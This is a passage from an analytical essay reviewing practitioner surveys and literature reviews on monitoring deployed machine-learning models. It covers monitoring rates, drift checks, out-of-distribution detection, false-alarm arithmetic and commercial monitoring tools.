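*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, run in early 2022. Of the 160 who answered a question about what share of deployed projects have monitored models, a third put it below 20%, and another 21% put it between 20% and 40%. The average answer was about 42%, taking the middle of each range.

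This result is an average of personal estimates about projects, not a count of models. Later researchers have summarised it as showing that most production models go unmonitored, which fits the average and the paper's own discussion, where the monitored share is put below 50%. The published margins of error, about a quarter of a percentage point, are much too small, since even a random sample of 160 answers would have a margin of about seven points. This sample was not random, because the survey team recruited through partner companies and social media. More respondents came from Brazil than from any other country.

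*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, and 77% said they monitor their production systems. This doesn't show that monitoring has spread since 2022, because the questions in the two surveys differ. Someone who monitors one model out of ten would answer yes in the later survey and "below 20%" in the earlier one.

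Seventy per cent of the 91 participants had encountered problems in live systems. The most common problems (38%) were with the quality of the model's output, which participants blamed on drift, bad data and unusual cases missing from the training data. Slow responses made up 25%, infrastructure 14%, and security and privacy 11%. An OOD detector could help with some of the output problems and perhaps with some attacks, but not with slow responses.

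Finding and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of participants and three days or more for about 40%. At that speed, monitoring mainly protects later users, not the first ones affected. The sample is biased towards Pakistan, Australia and the United States, where about four-fifths of the participants lived. Most came through LinkedIn and X, and another 28 were paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific.

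*The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), a survey with 135 responses, found that monitoring was the most common challenge, named by 42%. In-house systems made up 41% of the answers about monitoring tools, and Evidently, an open-source tool, made up 27%. Some questions had only 64 answers.

Practitioners also want more guidance. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, quotes repeated calls for advice on methods. NIST's AI centre had held three workshops with practitioners in 2025. Earlier interviews about safety-critical systems found a similar lack of technical guidance in safety standards.

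### Mostly summary statistics

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what teams record. It is based on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Participants described real incidents and explained how they had found the cause.

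| What teams recorded | Example | Focus groups (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on predictions | Share of positive predictions | 6 |
| Statistics on the model's inputs | Share of missing values per feature | 5 |
| Statistics on actions taken | Intervention rate | 4 |
| Statistics on outcomes | Conversion rate | 4 |
| Speed and similar measures of the running model | Time per prediction | 3 |
| Rules for input values | User's age between 18 and 100 | 2 |

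The catalogue contains no OOD score for single inputs. The rules in the last row come closest, because a team can apply them to one record. But a rule about age would catch an impossible value, such as 400, and miss an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values.

The larger surveys had similar results. In the 2022 survey, 63% of the 153 respondents said they monitored inputs and outputs, 62% said outputs and decisions, and only 13% said fairness. In their 2025 survey, Naveed and colleagues found that teams usually detect drift by comparing distributions, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which DataEval also offers. The tools named for this included Evidently, MLflow and Alibi Detect. Alibi Detect can also detect individual outliers, but the survey lists it only under data quality and drift.

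Some teams also stored their models' confidence scores, which are needed to apply a threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP). The survey doesn't report whether anyone used the scores to reject inputs.

These practitioners prefer drift monitoring partly because of the kind of work they do. In *The State of Production ML in 2025*, 43% of respondents said that fewer than a tenth of their models make predictions in real time, and 52% worked on demand forecasting. When a model forecasts sales for thousands of products overnight, its operators get a batch of predictions they can compare with last week's. Only 30% of respondents worked with images, the data researchers have mostly used to test OOD detectors.

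### A survey that did ask about OOD data

Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked about out-of-distribution (OOD) data directly. They had designed ML-On-Rails, a set of checks around a model that includes a maximum softmax probability (MSP) threshold for OOD inputs. It reports results using the status codes web servers use, such as 200 for success and 500 for an error, so that the surrounding software can detect when the model has failed.

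Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, 30 finished the survey and had relevant experience. When these 30 were asked to pick their five main problems with models in production, 19 chose silent failure, where a model gives a wrong answer without any error message, and 17 chose out-of-distribution data. Nineteen learned of faults from users' feedback and 16 from monitoring tools.

The 17 votes are hard to interpret because the option read "Out-of-distribution data (Training-serving skew)". Training-serving skew can mean that the company's software prepares data differently in training and in use, for example by recording a distance in kilometres in one and miles in the other. The remedy is to fix the software. Participants also rated "out-of-distribution data" among the hardest terms to understand or explain.

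After seeing one worked example, 24 of the 30 participants agreed that the protocol's out-of-distribution check was effective. They were judging the idea, since none of them had tested the check on a live system as part of the study. Support for error codes fell from 80% to 50% after the example, while support for checking the format and quality of inputs rose from 43% to 70%.

One participant suggested running the OOD check before the model, which would save computation on rejected inputs. That would require a detector other than MSP, which needs the model's output. Abdelkader and colleagues give their own example of using several techniques together, combining MSP with the energy score, but they do not report that any participant had used either score.

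### Why alerts tire people

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are OOD, and the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct.

In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD, r the share of these that the detector catches, and f the share of normal inputs that it flags, then

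share of alerts that are right = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

For half the alerts in this example to be right, the detector would have to flag only 0.9% of normal inputs while still catching 90% of the unusual ones. Many published detectors are much worse than the one in the example. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the energy score caught only about 26% of unfamiliar images in its original CIFAR-100 tests. With that detection rate, it would raise about 521 alerts in the example, of which 26 would be right.

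If an engineer needs two minutes to check each alert, 585 alerts take almost 20 hours. After a few days, the engineer will probably start to ignore them. False alarms matter less when the response is automatic and causes little inconvenience, such as a chatbot asking a customer to rephrase a question. OOD detection is therefore easier to use for triggering automatic responses within a product than for alerting staff.

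Counting the alerts can be more useful than checking each one. On a day with no OOD inputs, the detector would flag about 500 of the 10,000 inputs, with a standard deviation of about 22. A total of 585 is almost four standard deviations higher, so the team could be fairly sure that something had changed but wouldn't know which inputs were responsible. If only ten inputs were OOD, the expected total would be about 509, too close to 500 to stand out. The detector would still flag about nine of those ten, which matters if one of them could cause an accident.

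Drift monitors can raise false alarms. A team that tests 200 features every day at the 5% significance level should expect ten alerts a day even if nothing has changed. A stricter level reduces these, but it doesn't prevent alerts about real but harmless changes, such as a sale or a holiday that shifts the data without making the model less accurate. Leest and colleagues point out that neither the size of a change nor its source shows whether anyone needs to act.

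Outcomes could show whether a system was right, but they often arrive late or never. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. The focus groups also described how a system's own actions can hide these outcomes.

Only about 31 of the 91 participants in the 2025 survey answered the question about difficulties with monitoring. The largest group of complaints (40%) concerned extra work and cost, including fatigue from false alarms. Another 31% concerned set-up, including the choice of metrics and alert thresholds. One participant listed both "dealing with noisy alerts" and the difficulty of setting up accurate drift detection. The survey shows that some practitioners complain of alert fatigue, but it can't establish how many teams suffer from it.

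### What monitoring services offer

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison of tools. It reviews 94 sources, 37 from academic journals and conferences and 57 from elsewhere, such as tool websites and preprints. It lists 60 tools, including four services from large cloud providers and 24 subscription platforms.

For traditional models, these services mostly offer drift monitoring and data quality checks. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor, for example, compares distributions and applies statistical tests. Across the literature, the most commonly monitored properties included changes in inputs and predictions, safety, and operational measures such as speed and cost. Only two sources monitored concept drift.

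Monitoring services for generative AI more often examine each request. They record prompts and answers, use a second language model to judge the answers, or use guardrails to block content that breaks a policy. Most of the 24 subscription platforms cover only generative AI, so checks on individual requests are now common in commercial monitoring.

Unlike OOD detection, these checks look for forbidden or poor content, whether or not it is unusual. An OOD detector might miss a plainly worded request for help with a crime, because the request may closely resemble the training data, and might flag a harmless question in a rare dialect. The growth of guardrails is therefore weak evidence that companies have adopted the safety researchers' detectors.

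### Nine tests in live production

The 2026 review also recorded how well the developers of each approach or tool had tested it. This assessment covered 78 of the 94 sources, because the other 16 only described practitioners' experience. The "other" column in the table is for sources from outside academic journals and conferences.

| Evidence that the monitoring works | Academic | Other | Total |
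|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Test on a public dataset | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Test on a private dataset | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| User study | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Test in live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

More than half of the sources had no formal evaluation. Many of these were tool websites that reported how widely customers used the product. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and Superwise reports monitoring more than 10 billion predictions. These figures are evidence of adoption, but they don't measure how well the tools detect failures.

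Systems tested live include AlerTiger, which monitors models at LinkedIn, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which defend language models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. A live test is stronger evidence than a test on stored data, because in live systems workloads change and several things can go wrong at once. But it doesn't necessarily measure whether users benefit. Naveed and colleagues found that evaluations mostly measured technical detection and running costs, and rarely the effects on staff or the business.

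The review contains little about the safety researchers' methods. "OOD detection" was one of its search terms, but OOD data is not among the 15 monitored properties in its classification. Some detectors may fall under broader headings, such as trained classifiers that flag anomalies. Outlier detection appears mainly in the description of Alibi Detect and in an older review's list of methods. The review lists detecting previously unseen behaviour as an open problem.

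Calibration is also missing from the 15 properties, although the review briefly mentions monitoring it in predictive models. Calibration is hard to monitor because a team has to compare predictions with the correct answers, which 15 sources reported were late or unavailable. The review also lists measuring and communicating the uncertainty of traditional models' predictions as an open problem.

The absence of OOD detection here is stronger evidence about industry practice than it would be in an ordinary literature review, because Naveed and colleagues excluded methods that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that had no evidence of real deployment. These criteria removed most academic detectors, and what remained mostly covered other topics. However, they also excluded tools whose terms of use restrict research or comparison with competitors, and they examined only the first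 200 Google results.

### What a survey can reveal about a method

These surveys are good evidence of which problems practitioners notice and which tools they recognise, but poor evidence of which algorithms they use. Naming Evidently doesn't identify which of its tests a respondent runs, and the 41% of answers that named in-house monitoring systems don't identify the methods those systems use.

A survey about monitoring also misses some uses of these methods. A chatbot developer who sets a confidence threshold may consider it part of the chatbot's design and not mention it. Engineers apply temperature scaling before launch, so they may leave it out too. AugMix is used in training and ImageNet-C in testing, so a survey about live systems would miss them even if every company used them.

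The samples also do not represent the fields where a single strange input is most dangerous. The focus groups included no carmaker or hospital. In *The State of Production ML in 2025*, healthcare accounted for 4% of respondents and car companies for about 1%. In the 2025 survey of 91 people, healthcare made up 12% of the reported experience, but the results do not show those respondents' answers separately.

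A survey could measure the use of OOD detection with more concrete questions, such as whether a system ever rejects an input, what score it uses to decide, who chose the threshold and what happens after a rejection. People who have never heard the term "out-of-distribution" could answer most of these.
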